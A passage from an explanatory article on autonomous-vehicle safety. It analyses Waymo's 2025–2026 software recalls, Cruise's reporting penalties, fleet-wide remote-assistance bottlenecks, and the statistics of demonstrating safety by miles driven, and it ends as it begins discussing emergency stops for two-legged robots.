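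Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. In a later settlement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, imposed a further $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. Claims Journal (2024) reported a $112,500 penalty from California's utilities commission, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information. All three penalties were for what Cruise had failed to report, not for the design of the pull-over.

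In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the crash.

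## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Cruise recalled its software after a single crash, but several of the recalls by Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, involved no collision. Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. Its reports to NHTSA describe how protective rules failed in everyday service, and later events show how well the repairs worked.

Waymo owns its whole fleet and normally sends out new software, sometimes long before it files a recall, so these recalls did not send cars back to a workshop. Before the first of the six recalls, Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Every car had the new software by 26 December 2024, more than four months before the recall. The manufacturer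 writes these reports, so the explanations in them are Waymo's own.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | New software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then moved off too early | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
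| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software and operating changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped for an officer's hand signal, then moved off too early | New software |

The number of recalled vehicles rose mainly because the fleet grew. Each recall covered every car with the affected software, and the June recall left out cars that could not drive themselves on freeways. Press accounts disagree on how many vehicles the November recalls covered. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the June figure. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 for both. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall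 as the fleet's sixth since Waymo began, so the two November recalls were at least the seventh and eighth.

### Two rules for one school bus

An American school bus stops traffic with flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from its side, because children may be about to cross the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo's cars drove past such buses. The software had a rule for staying behind the bus's signals and another for not holding up priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. A car slowed or stopped correctly, but the software sometimes then determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the second rule made it drive on while the signals were still active.

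Waymo's cars had followed the priority-vehicle rule before without this problem. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, and with the new predictions it began to treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction.

Both rules are sensible, and in most situations only one applies. Both apply to a stopped school bus because the car should wait for it and also make way for it. The German guide to machine controls requires designers to set priorities wherever two protective functions could conflict, but designers must first notice the conflict. Twenty rules form $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs. An update to a component that many rules rely on, such as prediction, can trigger a conflict in any of those pairs, even if engineers tested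 each rule thoroughly.

Waymo remedied this by ranking the two rules, so that waiting for the bus now takes priority over clearing the way. A fixed ranking might occasionally delay an ambulance, but it suits this case because a child could be crossing in front of the bus.

Waymo found and fixed the problem fairly quickly. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers identified the cause in October, and every car had the correction by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions. It also pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This provides a second layer of protection, but a car has little time to react if a child steps out from behind the bus.

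### Passing buses after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses and asked the company to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that, according to the district, the violations continued after software updates, including five in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November cases may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but Waymo had finished installing it two weeks before the December case.

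A later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. It then sent remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

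The November fix had changed the ranking of two rules, but in this case the car waited and asked a remote agent, who was viewing the scene from another state. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the car treated it as permission to go. Software that is unsure commonly falls back on asking a human, which makes that person part of the evaluation step.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus remedy was adequate, because a majority of the reported passings had occurred after Waymo completed it. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* puts the inquiry's scope at 2,895 vehicles. Most of the passings could have come after the remedy even if they became less frequent, because the defect had been widespread for only about two months before it, while the period afterwards could be as long as a year. If the reports cover that whole year and only slightly more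 than half came after the fix, the weekly rate fell by about four-fifths. NHTSA's notice gives no totals, so the true change is unclear, but it does establish that the passings continued. The agency is still looking for the causes.

### Floodwater that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was that on faster roads the cars might slow for such water but not stop.

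The system detected the water, but its response was too weak. The report does not say why the designers chose this response. They may have been thinking of shallow water, which is much more common than deep water and safe for cars to cross at low speed. Stopping suddenly on a fast road also risks a rear-end collision.

A simple calculation shows how cautious the rule should be. Let $q$ be the chance that the water is too deep, $L_d$ the harm from driving into deep water, and $L_s$ the harm from stopping unnecessarily. Stopping is better when

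$$q L_d > (1-q)L_s, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{L_s}{L_s + L_d}.$$

If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about one in 1,000. If stopping on that road is itself dangerous, so that driving into deep water is only 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to about one in 21. When a car has detected water it may be unable to cross, the chance of deep water is probably above both thresholds.

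Slowing down resembles the partial spoilers that Airbus introduced after Warsaw, except that partial spoilers help to unlock the full response. Slowing down gives a car more time to assess the water, but the car will still drive into it unless the software can then decide to stop.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This is a more robust protection than having each car judge the floods it meets, because a car kept away from the water does not need to estimate its depth. But someone still has to predict where water will collect, and the restrictions withdraw the service from many roads that would have stayed passable. They were also an interim measure. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told the company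 to amend its report with a description of it.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo had prepared carefully for freeways. Before it offered freeway rides to the public, its cars carried employees, journalists and other guests on them for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The company also tested over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads. Construction zones still caused repeated trouble:

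| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One entry into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more entries in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving while it improves the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | The fleet receives new software |
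| 25 June | Freeway service starts to resume |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo issues an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the 13 events of April and May. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs announcing that a ramp was closed and into construction zones that the road authorities had scheduled. Waymo responded with measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. A month later, cars in the Bay Area that were already on the freeway entered construction zones by driving between the cones from the next lane.

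Waymo says its cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes began to merge.

The conflict between hazards is harder to settle than the one at the school bus, because no fixed ranking of the hazards is right. When a lorry swerves towards a car, a closed lane may be the safest place to go if it is empty, or the most dangerous if people are working in it. The software has to compare the two dangers in each case, which it cannot do if it has not recognised the construction zone.

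The June software improved recognition and gave construction zones more weight. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which is a sensible response to uncertainty. Waymo added better information about planned closures and more help from remote staff. The company told Fox News that the entries had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

### The November entries and the California ban

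The June remedy did not stop Waymo's cars from driving into closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Waymo's next report on closed lanes, 26E086, which lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued an update on 6 November, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

The eight incidents took place over 37 days, about one every four or five days. The three in the next three days are only weak evidence of a sharp increase, because all three cars entered closures on the same day and may well have met the same one. In that case, they amount to one failure that happened three times. The entries show that the update did not solve the problem, but not whether it made closures less dangerous overall.

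California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also listed incidents. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. If that date is correct, groups of three cars entered closed lanes twice in five days. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Rivers, it briefly drove on the shoulder to do so.

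The June repair did not quite cover that second incident. The new software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Police can hold back traffic anywhere on a freeway, for instance to clear debris, and the change would not help a car that detects no construction.

The DMV imposed its ban on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department found that the incursions had recurred despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), and it will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Although the order covered only California, Waymo then suspended freeway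 rides in all its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo filed both November recalls on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still developing a permanent fix at the end of the month. In early December, NHTSA's list of investigations included no Waymo case more recent than the school-bus inquiry.

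Keeping cars off freeways works for every kind of freeway closure, including those nobody has thought of. But it makes some trips longer, since freeway rides had cut some journey times in the Bay Area by as much as half. The cars also still encounter closed lanes on ordinary streets, though usually at lower speeds.

The other November recall resembles the school-bus defect. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's record, says that cars with software from before 17 September might stop for an officer's hand signal but not stay stopped. Waymo sent out a correction before filing the recall.

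In both defects, the car made the right decision and then reversed it. The brakes hold a stopped car in a passive safe state, but its software keeps deciding whether to go, and each new prediction or answer from remote staff could make it leave too early. A driver who has stopped for a police officer usually waits for a clear signal to move, and software can likewise require positive evidence that the reason for stopping has ended. At a school bus, that evidence would be a retracted stop arm and lights that are no longer flashing.

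### When every car stops to ask

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to cars that could not drive without working signals. Waymo said instead that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but that a car sometimes waits for remote staff to confirm that it can cross. During the power cut, it said, so many cars requested confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

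For one car, stopping to ask is a good response because it takes a minute and avoids a guess. The trouble comes from the number of cars. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 robotaxis and ten remote agents, and each answer takes one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks a question every five hours, which adds up to about three questions a minute. The agents can answer ten a minute, so cars hardly wait.

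Now suppose that during a power cut each car drives for only ten minutes between questions. If nobody had to wait, the fleet would ask nearly 100 questions a minute. The queue grows until so many cars are stuck in it that the rest ask only ten a minute. With $N$ cars, $\mu$ answers a minute and $T$ minutes of driving between questions, the number standing still settles at

$$N - \mu T = 1000 - 10 \times 10 = 900.$$

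Each car then stands still for about 90 minutes for every ten minutes it drives. No car has malfunctioned, and each is doing what would be safest if it were alone.

A safety analysis of a single car easily misses this. In the example, a car on an ordinary day spends about one minute in 300 waiting for an answer. If cars stop for unrelated reasons, the chance that three particular cars are all waiting at a given moment is $(1/300)^3$, or one in 27 million. If they stop for the same reason, such as a power cut that affects every car in the area, the chance could be as high as one in 300. Each stop also does more harm when several cars stop together, because traffic, including ambulances, can get round one stationary car much more easily than several at the same junction.

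Robotaxis in a fleet share software, maps and remote staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. The August 2025 update gave thousands of cars the same wrong response to school buses within weeks. Human drivers also follow each other into mistakes, but they vary more in what they notice.

Shared software also has a large advantage, because a correction can reach the whole fleet as fast as a fault can. Human drivers who pass stopped school buses can't all be corrected at once. If one car mistakenly enters a construction zone, the operator could also immediately close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet.

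More remote staff would shorten the queue, but a company would have to pay them to sit idle on nearly every other day. Waymo instead said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This means the cars send fewer questions to remote staff and rely more on their software. The wrong answer in Austin suggests that this need not make the cars less safe, because remote staff also make mistakes.

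California's rules now deal with some of these fleet effects. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that companies must report immobilised vehicles and answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This would help firefighters on most days, but in a power cut the order is useful only if the cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

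### Fixing one case at a time

Waymo calls its recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Engineers in every industry learn from incidents, and known defects should be corrected, but how much safety this approach can provide depends on how many kinds of incident have not happened yet.

A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gives an estimate. Suppose each kind of incident occurs at random at its own steady rate. Over a period $T$, count the kinds that occurred exactly once and call that number $N_1$. The expected rate of incidents of kinds not yet seen is then about

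$$\frac{N_1}{T}.$$

For example, suppose a fleet has 20 incidents in a year, of 12 different kinds, eight of which occurred only once. Even if engineers fix all 12 kinds perfectly, they should expect about eight incidents the next year, all of new kinds. The fixes are worthwhile because they cut the total by more than half, but many incidents remain. If most kinds had occurred several times, the engineers could expect far fewer new incidents.

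The estimate assumes that the fleet and its surroundings stay the same. The number of vehicles covered by Waymo's recalls grew from 3,067 to 4,488 in a year, and a larger fleet encounters unusual situations more often. Updates can also create new kinds of incident, as the change to prediction did.

The result also depends on what counts as one kind of problem. To avoid entering a closed freeway lane, a car may have to detect a sign at a ramp, a row of cones or a police roadblock, and a repair designed for one of these may not help with the others. Waymo's broader measures, such as slowing down whenever a car might be in a construction zone, are more likely to cover the next variation because they depend less on recognising its details.

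None of the 24 incidents in the two freeway reports led to a collision, which is encouraging, but 24 is a small sample. If one in 20 such incidents led to a collision, the chance of seeing none in 24 would be $0.95^{24}$, or about 29%. The true risk could be far lower than one in 20, since many closed lanes are empty and the cars can still brake for people and vehicles they detect.

These recalls do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and the company reports that they have far fewer serious crashes. Recall reports list failures but not the times a car did the right thing. The June report does not give the number of closures the cars met that spring, and thirteen entries would be a bad result out of 1,000 closures but a good one out of a million. The report does show that Waymo considered its freeway software ready for service on 25 June. By October, its cars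 were entering closed lanes again.

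## Trying to prove safety by miles driven

A company could also test safety without listing dangerous situations, by running the machine in real conditions, counting the people it hurts, and comparing the rate with that of human drivers. Every mile tests the whole system, including its response to situations nobody thought of. The method is sound, but it takes a great many miles, and the result applies only to the machine and conditions tested.

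### How many miles without a death

Suppose that deaths occur at random at an average rate of $r$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is then $e^{-rn}$. If that chance is only 5%, a fleet with a death rate of $r$ or worse would rarely have such a clean record, and statisticians say they are 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Setting $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

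American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

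Such a record shows only that the fleet is no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is better takes longer, because chance can hide a small difference. If the fleet's true rate is a fraction $A$ below the human rate $H$, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed can be written as

$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2 H}\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2.$$

The first number in the bracket limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%. The second gives an 80% chance of recognising a fleet that really is safer.

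| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Because $A$ is squared, proving a small improvement takes a very large number of miles. A fleet with 5% fewer deaths would need to drive 215 billion miles to prove it, which would take 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

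The tests that regulators require are far shorter. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a driverless permit. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, an average driver has a 91% chance of driving that far without a reported crash, so the test may expose a very bad system but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

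### The same problem in aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier, because some airliner equipment had to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could shorten the testing time. Testing many copies at once helps too little. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, even 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

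The two NASA researchers also considered programs that improve as engineers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs appear first, so each remaining one takes longer to find.

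Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Readers often thought they had set a numerical limit on what anyone can prove about software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explaining that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can practically collect.

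For cars, matching human drivers is about 270 times less demanding than meeting the aviation target, since at 25 mph human drivers have one death in about 3.7 million hours. A large commercial fleet can drive the necessary miles, but it does so with the public on board and on the roads around it. Kalra and Paddock are still right that companies could not use death rates to prove safety before release. They also acknowledged that waiting for proof could delay a technology that would have saved lives.

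### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and divides crashes into eleven types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

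| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
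| Injury, motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own counts, with the human figures taken as exact. The figures include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

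The human figures in the comparison are more debatable than Waymo's. Waymo's researchers started from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that last correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

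The average human driver is also a low bar in some ways, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance, summarises a comparison of claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Old cars therefore explain little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

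An independent study broadly agrees with Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes, but a single overall percentage leaves out large differences between cities and types of crash.

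*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the uncertain mileage estimates by comparing only the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot show how often the cars crash.

Together, these findings are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. The estimated injury rate for human drivers would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference. The figures exclude freeways, so they don't show how safely the cars drive there.

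### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. If no one had died in a crash involving those cars, the 95% upper limit on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national figure of 1.09.

The California State Assembly's paper counts two deaths in crashes that automated-vehicle companies had reported to NHTSA since 2021. If both involved Waymo's cars during these miles, the rate would be 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 2.7. The true rate could then be anywhere from a twelfth of the national average to more than double it. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

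The low number of serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too. Many road deaths involve speeding, alcohol or unbelted passengers, and Waymo designs its service to avoid all of these. It would be surprising if serious injuries fell by 95% and deaths did not fall at all. But this inference depends on a robotaxi's worst crashes resembling a human driver's, and the dragging in San Francisco shows that they can differ.

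Direct proof of safety might be possible soon. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have about an 87% chance of showing that it is safer than average within 580 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles for this case, which is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. The formula relies on an approximation that fails when few deaths are expected, an objection raised in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement avoids this problem because about 100 deaths would be expected over that distance.

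The choice of human benchmark also changes the rate a fleet has to beat. Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. It cites 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so counting crashes instead would raise the required distance by about 9%. Waymo raises a problem with the opposite effect. National crash totals count a crash between two cars once, even though both drivers were in a crash. In 2022, the American rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is the right comparison for a fleet that counts every crash its cars are in.

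### Dangers that have not appeared yet

A long driving record does limit how often unforeseen types of accident are likely to happen, as long as conditions stay the same. If some type of accident has never happened in 271.3 million miles, it probably happens less than 1.1 times per 100 million miles. But a fleet driving ten billion miles a year could still have 110 such accidents annually without contradicting the record. The record also doesn't limit how bad one of them could be, and a fault in shared software could cause many on the same day.

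Good's method, used in the account of Waymo's recalls to estimate a rate, also gives the chance that the next event will be of a new type. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 events, and 120 of them were the only one of their type. If you pick one of the 1,000 at random, the chance that none of the other 999 shares its type is 120 in 1,000, or 12%. Comparing the next event with all 1,000 is nearly the same as comparing a recorded event with the other 999, so the chance that the next event is of a new type is also about 12%.

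Koopman, who criticised Cruise's software, has argued that rare types of situation may form a heavy tail, meaning that each is so unusual that a developer may never meet it in testing, but there are so many that together they cause a large share of the problems. If so, fixing every problem found on the road would improve safety only slowly.

Two fleets with equally good records can differ in how much safer they become when engineers fix the problems they have seen. Suppose each fleet meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles on average. The first can meet ten types of surprise, each once per million miles, while the second can meet 10,000 types, each once per billion miles. After ten million miles, each fleet has had about 100 surprises. If engineers then fix every type they have seen, the first fleet has hardly any surprises left, because it has almost certainly met all ten types.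 The second has met about 100 of its 10,000 types, so its rate falls by only about 1%.

These fleets have the same average, but they differ in the number of types seen only once, which is probably zero in the first fleet and about 99 out of 100 in the second. A company could therefore use its own incident records to estimate whether robotaxis have a heavy tail. If they do, the company should not expect future repairs to reduce harm as quickly as past ones did. A heavy tail does not make a robotaxi worse than a person, since human drivers also meet strange situations and sometimes handle them badly.

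### New software and new places

Strigini describes the RAND calculation as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo's record meets neither condition, because it combines data from many software releases and a growing number of cities. One update in 2025 gave the whole fleet a new fault around school buses.

Most of the software carries over between releases, so restarting the count with each one would be too strict. Doing so still shows how much the pooled figure depends on that continuity. Quartz (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million miles up to March 2026, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. If one release ran for those three months without a death, its own record would show only that its death rate was below six per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human average.

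Injury crashes are much easier to monitor than fatal ones because they happen more often. At its usual rate, Waymo would have about 34 injury crashes in 50 million miles, compared with nearly 190 for human drivers. If the company examined each software release separately, it would notice within a few months that one had doubled the injury rate, but it would not notice in that time that one had doubled the risk of a very rare kind of fatal crash.

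It is similarly unclear how much of the old evidence applies in a new city. Waymo had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix by June 2026 but only 8.6 million in Atlanta. According to Quartz, analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the record provides little evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

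### Simulation, selected tests and safety cases

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road miles with simulation, tests of particular scenarios and small pilot services. They also recommended rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

Developers can test cars over many more miles in simulation than on roads. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the claim that the cars would avoid many deaths that people cause. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it provides little evidence about crashes that only a robotaxi would have. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated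 tests feasible, and that the main doubt had moved to whether the simulated world and the program that judges the results were correct.

Testing selected scenarios shortens the work further. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* estimates a crash rate from 118 test cases of 15 seconds each, about half an hour of driving. If the researchers had drawn the cases at random, passing all 118 would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails fewer than 2.5% of such cases. Any stronger claim depends on how well the chosen cases and their weights represent real traffic. The method can be very efficient for known kinds of danger, but it can't assign a weight to a situation its designers left out.

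Companies can combine all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. Waymo uses one to decide whether a new version is ready, and later checks that decision against the crash record. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended that developers state such claims explicitly, because "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions". Critics can at least find a wrong assumption when the claim is explicit.

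The weak point is how sure anyone can be of the argument. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider some uncertainty inevitable and expect expert judgement to remain important. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a robot's protective stop fails at most once in 10,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, the stop might fail every time. In the worst case, the chance of failure on the next use is

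$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0101,$$

or about one in 100. Nearly all of that comes from the expert's doubt. A hundred successful stops in realistic conditions would practically rule out a stop that always fails, so even a modest operating record can make a safety case much stronger. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, though often still several orders of magnitude short of what the most critical systems require.

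Developers can also count events that tend to precede harm. If an event happens 1,000 times as often as injuries do, developers can measure its rate as precisely as the injury rate in a thousandth of the miles. For example, California now requires companies to report hard braking by test vehicles. Hard braking is a sensible choice because 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which are also the crashes where Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest. But hard braking is a useful indicator only while its relation to harm stays the same. If a software change made vehicles brake less readily, companies would report fewer events even though the vehicles might hit more people.

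### Counting hours in homes

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers depend on recorded mileage, crash reports required by federal rules, and police records of human driving. A similar comparison for a home or humanoid robot would need a record of its hours of use, reliable injury reports, and an injury rate for people doing the same chores. Many household injuries are burns and bruises that nobody reports, so the human injury rate could be harder to establish than the robot's.

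Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots in homes, each working two hours a day, for a total of 730,000 hours a year. If they seriously injure no one in that year, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one serious injury per 244,000 hours. But a million robots used in the same way would work 730 million hours a year, and at that rate they could cause up to about 3,000 serious injuries.

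Hours of housework are also harder to combine than miles of driving. An hour of folding laundry is hardly evidence that a robot can safely carry a pan of hot oil past a child. If the robots divided their time equally among 20 chores, a year without injuries would give 36,500 hours per chore, enough to claim fewer than one serious injury per 12,000 hours of that chore. A chore added by a software update would start with no hours.

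## The emergency stop of a walking robot

Before a humanoid robot has a safety record, its maker has to decide what its emergency stop should do. On most machines the stop cuts the power, but a two-legged robot that loses power while walking falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

A robot on two legs has no passive safe state until it sits, kneels or lies down. At short notice, the best it can do is stand still, an active safe state that depends on its sensors, computer and motors. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap".

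### Why a walking robot cannot freeze

A two-legged robot keeps its balance by adjusting the forces in its joints many times a second. Without power, its knees and hips fold and it collapses within a second or so. Brakes in every joint would prevent the folding, but a robot that locked its joints in mid-step would still fall, because it would be on one foot with its weight moving forwards.

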